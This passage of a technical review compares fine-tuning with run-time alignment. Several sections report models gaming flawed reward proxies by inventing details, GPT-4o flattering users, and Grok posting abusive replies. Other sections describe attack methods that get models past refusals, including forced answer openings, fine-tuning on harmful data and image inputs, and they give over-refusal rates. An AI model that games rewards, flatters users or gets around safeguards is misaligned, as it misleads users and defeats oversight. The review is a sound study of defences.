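| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy measured factual accuracy. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, so models trained against it made up even more than before. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, so models trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it.

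This is direct evidence that a trained model can carry an exploit into new situations. It is weaker evidence that best-of-N avoids the problem, because the researchers did not test best-of-N on these questions. The Qwen proxy already scored invented details above honest uncertainty in the untrained models' answers, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations, so best-of-N would probably favor inventions too while using that proxy. The researchers also did not match the two methods' KL divergence.

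Learning to exploit a reward can affect more than a model's style. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the findings that models that learn to cheat can develop emergent misalignment and that inoculation prompting reduces it. Højmark and colleagues' o3 results suggest the same, but neither study used RLHF with a model of human preferences. Exploits can also arise when the weights are unchanged. Biddulph and Carroll found that optimized prompts can contain them, and a system prompt applies to every request until someone edits it.

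*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at equal KL divergence. It calculates the highest possible reward at each divergence for a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. But the study appears to measure the same reward that the methods optimized, so it shows that best-of-N uses divergence efficiently, not that it resists over-optimization. An efficient optimizer could even start exploiting a proxy reward's errors at a lower divergence.

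Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the true reward can grow exponentially as the proxy's errors increase or the KL penalty weakens. This result applies to the tilted distribution however a developer approximates it. Averaging several reward models closes the gap if their errors are unbiased and independent, but not if they all make the same mistake. Developers can average reward models both in training and at run time.

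The contrast between the approaches is therefore only partly established. The way selection works means it can be undone, and several experiments show that exploits learned in training spread. But no study here shows that best-of-N does less harm than training while both are in use with the same flawed reward.

### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one reference model and one proxy reward, with people judging the answers. Researchers would apply best-of-N, soft best-of-N and reward-guided decoding at many strengths, and save checkpoints throughout PPO and DPO training. They would compare the methods at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy score, because Gao and colleagues found that the two comparisons can give different impressions. They would have to estimate the divergence for best-of-N, since the usual formula gives only an upper bound.

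The most informative prompts, such as questions about things that don't exist, would be unlike those used for training and tuning. If best-of-N invented as many details as a trained model with the same proxy score, its only advantage would be that a developer can switch it off. If it invented fewer, training itself would be causing additional harm. Testing the trained models without a reward model would then show how far that harm extends to other tasks.

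## Which safeguards hold under attack, and what do they refuse by mistake?

A flawed reward can cause a model to fail by accident, but some users cause failures deliberately by disguising or rephrasing a dangerous request until the model answers it. A safeguard has to withstand these attempts without also declining harmless requests (over-refusal), because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

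Even a filter that rarely stops harmless requests can stop more of them than dangerous ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones.

Supporters of fine-tuning and of training-free safeguards disagree about which kind of refusal is harder to defeat, and how many harmless requests it costs.

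### The survey's experiment

Pan and colleagues compared three training-free methods, one applied before decoding, one during and one after, with SafeDecoding, which they classify as fine-tuning. They tested all four on Llama-2-7B-chat with 456 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 attacks from SafeEdit and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA.

| Method | Survey's category | Harmful requests blocked (AdvBench) | Attacks blocked (SafeEdit) | Harmless questions refused (TruthfulQA) |
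|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | Before decoding | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | During decoding | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | After decoding | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

The table can't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that training-free methods can match or beat fine-tuning on both safety and helpfulness, because every row starts from a safety-trained model. The first row is therefore the fine-tuning result. The trained model blocked all but one of the plain requests but failed on 312 of the 500 attacks.

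SafeDecoding is also an odd representative of fine-tuning because it is a decoding method. It mixes the model's token probabilities with those of a helper model tuned for safety. The survey classifies Aligner, a trained corrector, as training-free, so SafeDecoding could have been in the same group.

RA-LLM removes random parts of a request and tests whether the model still accepts it. This can work because many attacks depend on exact wording, while a dangerous request is often still recognizable with some words missing. Dropping words can also garble a harmless question, which may explain why RA-LLM refused 272 harmless questions. Since RA-LLM tests variations of the request, its results are weak evidence about methods that filter or rewrite a finished answer.

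SCANS, which steers activations toward or away from refusal, has the best combination of scores, but the tests suited it. The survey took its choice of AdvBench and TruthfulQA from the SCANS paper. It tested on 456 of AdvBench's 520 requests and 753 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, leaving out 64 of each. SCANS computes its refusal vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, which suggests that the missing items were used to compute the vector. If so, SCANS, unlike URIAL, was built with examples of the same two kinds of question it was tested on.

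The refusal rates are also rough because Pan and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which can mistake a cautious answer for a refusal and miss a refusal in unusual words. They treat the rates as partial evidence of lost knowledge, but a model may refuse a question it could answer correctly. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so the results don't show how the methods handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

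The experiment shows that a run-time method can greatly improve a safety-trained model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks, and that the number of harmless questions refused by mistake varies enormously between methods. SCANS and RA-LLM differed by a single attack on SafeEdit, yet SCANS refused far fewer harmless questions, only 6. But nobody designed new attacks against these defenses, as a determined attacker would.

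### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

The unmodified model scores almost perfectly on plain requests but poorly on attacks. This fits the argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On this account, an answer that starts with a refusal stays safe, but if something makes the model start differently, it continues much as a model without safety training would.

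Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Base models have no safety training, but forcing them to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A few words were enough to make these models look safe, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

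They also measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. The arithmetic of whole answers allows this shortcut:

π(harmful answer) = π(its opening) × π(the rest, given the opening)

If safety training cuts the probability of a harmful opening to 0.001 but leaves the probability of completing the answer after that opening at 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. But if an attacker gets the model past the opening, the probability that it completes the answer is 0.9.

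Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to learn to abandon them.

Qi and colleagues tested a repair on Llama-2-7B-chat. They fine-tuned the model on 256 "safety recovery examples" they had written, which start with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. To preserve the model's usual behavior, they added ordinary requests paired with its original answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 330 instructions.

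| What the attacker controls | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| The first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| The first 40 tokens of the answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training worked best against attacks on the opening of a response, which the training directly imitates. It only halved the success rate of optimized requests. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal.

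Later studies support the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with training in stages on how strongly they suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as high with staged training. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also better resisted attacks that target the opening of the answer.

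*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's activations can be used to detect a harmful answer long after the model has begun writing it. The method inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the activations at those tokens. These activations separate harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the answer's last token do, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. A developer with access to activations could therefore stop a harmful answer partway through without retraining the model.

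### Safeguards that users can remove

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's system prompt, filters or decoding rules, because these are separate text and programs. Trained refusals do come with the weights, which is the best argument for fine-tuning in this setting, but users can remove those refusals with further fine-tuning.

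Fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training in a few steps. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful instructions it followed rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its responses, as expected under the shallow-safety account, which holds that safety training mainly affects those tokens.

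Even ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, though Gemma's barely changed.

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that protects the opening. It multiplies each token's usual training signal by a weight:

w_t = 2 · σ( β_t · log( π_aligned(y_t) / π(y_t) ) )

Here π_aligned is the model before the new training, π is the model being trained, and both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. β_t sets how strongly the loss protects position t. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes a token more likely. For a token that has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 if β_t is 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 if β_t is 0.1, which they used after the fifth.

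| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat | Harmful instructions followed, ordinary loss | Harmful instructions followed, protective loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected model learned to summarize almost as well as with the ordinary loss, but its math accuracy reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The protective loss function suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, because the company chooses the loss. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Recovery training doesn't solve this problem either, since the deepened model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

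Released weights therefore need safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method for this and applied it to refusals and to restricting knowledge useful for building weapons. It reports that this was the first method to withstand the paper's extensive attacks. The result is promising, but it covers only the attacks the researchers tried. A developer must choose the protection before release and can't recall the weights afterward, while attackers can keep trying new kinds of training.

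### Images can bypass refusals learned from text

Developers often build a model that accepts images by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model. Pan and colleagues explain that the two parts are trained separately, so images and text can produce activations in different regions of the model's internal space. Refusals learned from text then work less well when part of the request is in an image.

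CMRM and VLM-Guard act on this mismatch directly by shifting the activations back toward the region where the language model's safety training applies. CoCA instead amplifies the effect of a safety prompt on the token probabilities, much as *SDA* does with an alignment instruction.

*ETA* (2024) checks the input image and guides the answer without changing the model's weights. It evaluates the image with a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well images and text match, and uses a text reward model to help judge safety. If it finds a problem, it starts the answer with a fixed safe opening, then samples several versions of each following sentence and keeps the best. This search is meant to protect the rest of the answer, since the opening alone would be as shallow as the safety training Qi and colleagues criticize.

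The paper tests ETA on seven models, most with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and five sets of harmful requests, comparing it mainly with the image-describing method ECSO. ETA needs no new training data, but it uses a reward model with 8 billion parameters, about as many as most of the models it protects, and every extra version of a sentence takes more computation.

### Claude Fable 5: one model behind two sets of safeguards

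Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with both trained refusals and separate classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, and only approved organizations can use it, which suggests that Anthropic did not consider the trained model alone safe enough for the public.

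The filters held up well in tests before launch. Outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

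Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. The weaker model was used in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a rate of over-refusal. Most questions about biology and chemistry, however, went to Opus 4.8, including ordinary scientific questions from researchers. The researchers still got an answer, which is better than a refusal, but not from the model they had chosen.

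Three days after launch, the US government restricted access to both models because of a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow bypass did not justify a recall. It added that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

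Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The US government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and the commerce secretary also confirmed the change, according to Fortune (2026).

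The episode shows the main advantage of a separate filter, which is that its developer can update it after release. Anthropic fixed the weakness in less than three weeks with a new classifier, but it could not have fixed weights that users had already downloaded. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A single success rate also doesn't show how harmful each unsafe answer is. The survey's experiment counts them all equally, but an answer that any older model would give does much less damage than one that makes a whole class of attacks possible. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find, but the industry has not yet agreed on a scale.

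### How much a second layer adds

Adding a filter to a trained model helps most when the two fail on different requests. If each misses one attack in 50 and their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in 2,500. The filter adds nothing if it misses every attack that the model misses. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes training and run-time control as complementary, because training sets the model's general default behavior, while run-time controls can adapt to a particular situation and record why they blocked a request.

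Anthropic also analyzes past use for attacks that got through, and keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to do so. It still depends on the filters, however. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had not found its trained refusals strong enough to compensate for the classifiers' shortcomings.

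## Cost, access and speed: when each approach is chosen

A developer pays for fine-tuning once, while most training-free methods add a cost to every request, so the cheaper choice depends on how much text the model will produce. Many developers use closed models and can choose only from the methods the provider allows.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the program must also work backward through the network to find out how each weight should change. For a model with W weights, fine-tuning on D tokens therefore takes 6WD operations. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for each one it delivers. The two cost the same when

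6 · W · D = 15 · 2 · W · T,  so  T = D/5

where T is the number of tokens delivered to users. The size of the model cancels out. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens costs as much computation as the extra samples of best-of-16 over 20 million delivered tokens, or about 67,000 answers of 300 tokens. A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day gets there in a week.

Best-of-16 matches the compute of a small fine-tuning job much sooner. Three passes through 1,000 examples of 500 tokens make 1.5 million training tokens, and best-of-16 uses as much compute after 1,000 answers. The 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI spent on training the largest InstructGPT would have been enough to run best-of-16 for about a billion delivered tokens. A popular product can deliver that many quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At one 300-token answer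 each per week, they would have used up a billion tokens in just over an hour.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in both methods. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the text it trains on, and a reward model and a reference model process that text. If all three models are the same size, this raises the total from 6 to 12 operations per weight and token. But best-of-16 also needs a reward model to process all 16 answers, which adds 32 operations to the 30 already counted. With both corrections, T is 0.19D, almost the same as before.

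Collecting data for fine-tuning can cost more than the computation, since people have to write or compare answers. Best-of-N avoids this expense only if a suitable reward model already exists. It delays the response, whereas a fine-tuned model answers as fast as the original.

Fine-tuning also has to be repeated when the underlying model changes, so it is not quite a one-time cost. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models on the same date as the models they are based on. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, for example, will be shut down in January 2027, after 21 months.

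### Prompts, helper models and steering vectors

Best-of-16 is among the training-free methods that use the most computation. The table applies the same calculation to other methods, for 300-token answers from Llama-2-7B. The last column shows how many tokens each method can deliver before its extra computation equals that of fine-tuning on 100 million tokens.

| Addition | Extra computation per answer | Break-even point |
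|---|---|---|
| 15 more answers | 1,500% | 20 million tokens |
| 1,000-token system prompt, processed every time | 333% | 90 million tokens |
| Second model of the same size | 100% | 300 million tokens |
| 1,000-token system prompt, cached | about 4% | about 8 billion tokens |
| Steering vector at one layer | 0.00003% | about 1,000 trillion tokens |

A server that caches a prompt processes it once and reuses the intermediate results. The model still has to use those results to generate each new token, which accounts for the 4%. Applying a steering vector takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with about 13.5 billion operations to generate the token.

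Pan and colleagues rate every category of training-free method as weak on real-time efficiency. This is clearly wrong for a fixed steering vector. They give yes-or-no ratings without measurements, and they also call for common measures of memory, processor use and time. Their general warning about delay is fair for methods that sample, search or check. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that answers from its GPT-5.6 models can pause for several seconds while classifiers review them for misuse.

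Customers of closed models pay by the token. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those rates and without caching, a 1,000-token system prompt adds $5 to the cost of 1,000 requests, whereas generating 15 extra 300-token answers per request adds $112.50. The difference is larger if the model reasons before it answers, since Anthropic bills reasoning as output.

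Caching lowers the cost of the prompt further. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store a prompt and a discounted rate to reuse it. If reuse costs less than three quarters of the normal rate, caching saves money from the second request onward. Anthropic has lowered the minimum length for caching from 1,024 tokens on Claude Opus 4.8 to 512 on Opus 5, so a 1,000-token prompt can now be cached.

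### What closed providers allow

Methods that correct token probabilities require access to them, which the newest closed models mostly don't provide. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and similar settings, along with requests for token probabilities, whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rejects changes to the temperature and to the two settings that limit which tokens can be sampled.

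Google also seems to have removed token probabilities from its newer Gemini models. In a developer forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message stating that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support them, and reports that the feature had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, found them missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but still available from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

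On such models, these limits rule out proxy-tuning, ARGS and the methods that contrast two prompts. Steering is impossible too. Best-of-N still works because the default settings produce varied answers.

Pan and colleagues say that decoding-stage methods are unusable on closed models, which is now nearly true except for search methods that need only text. Even those methods require the provider to let the program continue an answer from a chosen point, and every branch costs money. Their survey also describes another possible exception, δ-Unlearning, which learns a correction from two small models and applies it to a larger "black-box" model. This works if the provider hides the weights but reveals enough token probabilities, which fewer providers now do.

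Providers can fine-tune proprietary models for customers without giving them the weights, so the survey is less accurate when it calls fine-tuning infeasible for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. For Gemini, Google offers supervised fine-tuning (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*) and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (Google Cloud, *About preference tuning for Gemini models*). A customer may therefore be able to change the weights of some Gemini models but not read their token probabilities.

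OpenAI is withdrawing its equivalent service. In May 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. After that, customers who want to change the behavior of OpenAI's models will mostly have to use prompts or process the finished answers.

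### Two quick changes that went wrong

Speed is a common argument for training-free methods, since a company can edit a prompt in minutes. Two incidents from 2025 show how much this speed helps.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

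OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The prompt may also have contributed. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The leaked text included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

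The prompt edit came first, but restoring the old weights took only about a day longer. Fine-tuning is therefore easy to reverse if the developer has kept an earlier version. Finding the cause and training a corrected model take longer. OpenAI had also failed to catch the problem during the slower process of training. Its automated tests and a small user trial gave good results, and it had no test for flattery before launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

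A software update on the night of July 7, 2025, changed the behavior of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, without any new training. The update added outdated instructions to the ones Grok followed when replying to posts, and Grok then wrote antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

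xAI removed and tested parts of the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. These lines told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As a result, Grok repeated the views of extremist posts instead of declining to respond. This explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a separate change to xAI's published instructions a few days earlier, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and considers Grok's training a likely factor.

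Changing the wording of xAI's prompt did as much damage as changing GPT-4o's weights had, and it took effect overnight. Prompt edits therefore need testing before release, as new models do. The problem was at least easy to diagnose, because xAI could delete a line of the prompt and check the effect.

Later attempts to correct Grok had mixed results. Willison (2025) reports that a week after the incident, xAI changed the prompts of its new Grok 4 model to stop it from searching for Elon Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. But Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving Grok's political problems. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

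Tests by The New York Times, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, fit this account. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on economics and government. On social issues such as abortion, the answers still leaned left.

### Many users with different preferences

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that a single default could not suit everyone who used ChatGPT. In Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, the reward r(x,y,u) depends on the user u as well as on the prompt and answer. With the usual KL penalty, each user then has a separate tilted distribution:

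π_u(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y,u)/β) / Z(x,u)

The reference model is the same for everyone, so a provider can keep one copy and store only what differs between users. For a million users of Llama-2-7B, with two bytes for each stored number, the storage needed is roughly:

| Stored for each user | Size per user | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the weights | 13.5 gigabytes | 13.5 petabytes |
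| Small LoRA adapter | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 terabytes |
| Steering vector | 8 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes |
| Short written profile | 1 kilobyte | 1 gigabyte |

A shared model also lets a provider process many users' requests together. The table shows that a full copy of the model for each user is impractical but a small trained adapter is affordable, so cost alone doesn't rule out fine-tuning for each user. Xie and colleagues report that HYDRA, which trains a small component for each user on top of a shared model, performed notably better than prompting.

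Providers can also mix a few preferences at run time instead of tuning many copies of a model. By mixing helpfulness and harmlessness as Mitchell and colleagues did, a provider could offer each user a different balance without training a 70B model for each. But their experiment covered two general goals rather than the preferences of real users, and running the small models adds computation to every answer.

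One person's conversations rarely contain enough feedback to learn from, which limits every approach. Xie and colleagues suggest pooling feedback from people with similar preferences. Personalizing a model can also encourage flattery. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased flattery broadly.

### Moving the gains into the weights

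Developers can try out a behavior with a training-free method and then train the model to reproduce it. In context distillation, the model learns to behave without a prompt as it does with one. For a prompt c, training minimizes

L = E[ KL( π(·|c,x) ‖ π_θ(·|x) ) ]

Here π is the frozen model given the prompt, π_θ is the model being trained without the prompt, and E is the average over requests x. A simpler version generates answers with the prompt in place, deletes the prompt, and trains on the remaining requests and answers. Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a prompt with instructions to discuss values and ethics.

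Distilling a cached 1,000-token prompt saves little computation, as the break-even table shows. Distillation makes more sense when the instructions are very long, or when the model has to keep the behavior without them. Afterward, the developer can no longer change the behavior by editing a sentence in the prompt.

The savings are larger for best-of-N. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues) and BOND (best-of-N distillation) train a model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would select from many. The target is the reference distribution multiplied by N · u^(N−1), where u is the share of answers with a lower reward. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer with the median reward becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

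A simple form of distillation trains the model on the winners of best-of-16. Each training token takes 32 operations per weight to generate the 16 answers, plus 6 for the training itself. Best-of-16 without distillation generates 15 extra answers, which takes 30 extra operations per weight for each delivered token. Distillation therefore uses less compute overall once the model has delivered about 1.3 times as many tokens as it trained on. If a reward model of the same size scores all 16 answers, both approaches take 32 more operations per weight for each token, and the figure falls to about 1.1. After distillation, however, the developer can't lower N, the number of answers sampled, if the reward model turns out to be flawed.

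Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, keep the repeated sampling and train the model to make better use of it. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability p of a correct answer even when N attempts would almost certainly include one. Their method multiplies the training signal for each example by

w = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 64, w is about 0.72 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and practically zero for one it solves half the time. Training then concentrates on problems where more attempts might still fail. The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B on competition mathematics:

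| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning for 64 attempts | 13.5% | 67.6% |

The trained model is better with repeated sampling and apparently slightly worse without it, although the drop in the first column is close to the margin of error. The gain from repeated sampling is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer from the samples.

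For best-of-N with a reward model, the method weights each answer by N · u^(N−1), which is also BoNBoN's target. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this version only on a protein-generating model. On the simpler of two tasks, it raised even the average reward of a single sample, from 3.18 to 9.82 for N = 8, but on the harder task single samples got worse. They did not test whether it helps a chatbot with an imperfect reward model.

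### Matching methods to situations

Pan and colleagues recommend training-free alignment when computation or data is scarce, the weights are inaccessible, the change is urgent, fine-tuning might damage the model's knowledge, or the goal is mainly style or ethical compliance. The advice on style rests on URIAL, which fell well behind better-tuned models in later tests. The results so far support more specific choices:

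| Situation | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An urgent change to a deployed model | Edit the system prompt, test it, and keep the old weights | OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt a day before it finished restoring the old model; untested instructions caused Grok's abusive posts |
| A base model, a few dozen examples and short conversations | Put the examples in the prompt | With 3 to 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with prompting than with fine-tuning |
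| A closed model and a task with automatic scoring | Revise the prompt automatically | GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 |
| Low traffic and a reliable reward model | Best-of-N | It outperformed guidance of partial answers in two studies, and at N = 16 it costs less computation than 100 million tokens of training until 20 million delivered tokens |
| High traffic and a stable goal | Fine-tune, or distill best-of-N | Training adds no computation to later answers |
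| A large open model that is too expensive to tune | Correct it with a small tuned model | Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average at 70B, but only about half in math |
| A system prompt that may push the model to lie | Steer activations selectively | Steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% |
| A skill the model rarely shows | Reinforcement learning, often after worked examples | Training raised one 32B model's math score by 37 points; written lessons raised another's by 4 |
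| Many users with different preferences | One shared model with a profile, vector or small adapter for each user | A million full copies of a 7B model would need 13.5 petabytes, and a million adapters 8.4 terabytes |
| A hosted model with dangerous abilities | Trained refusals and a separate filter | Anthropic blocked a newly found bypass of Fable 5 in under three weeks by training a new classifier |
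| Weights that anyone can download | Safeguards trained into the weights | Users can leave out prompts and filters, but six updates on harmful examples also undid most of Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals |
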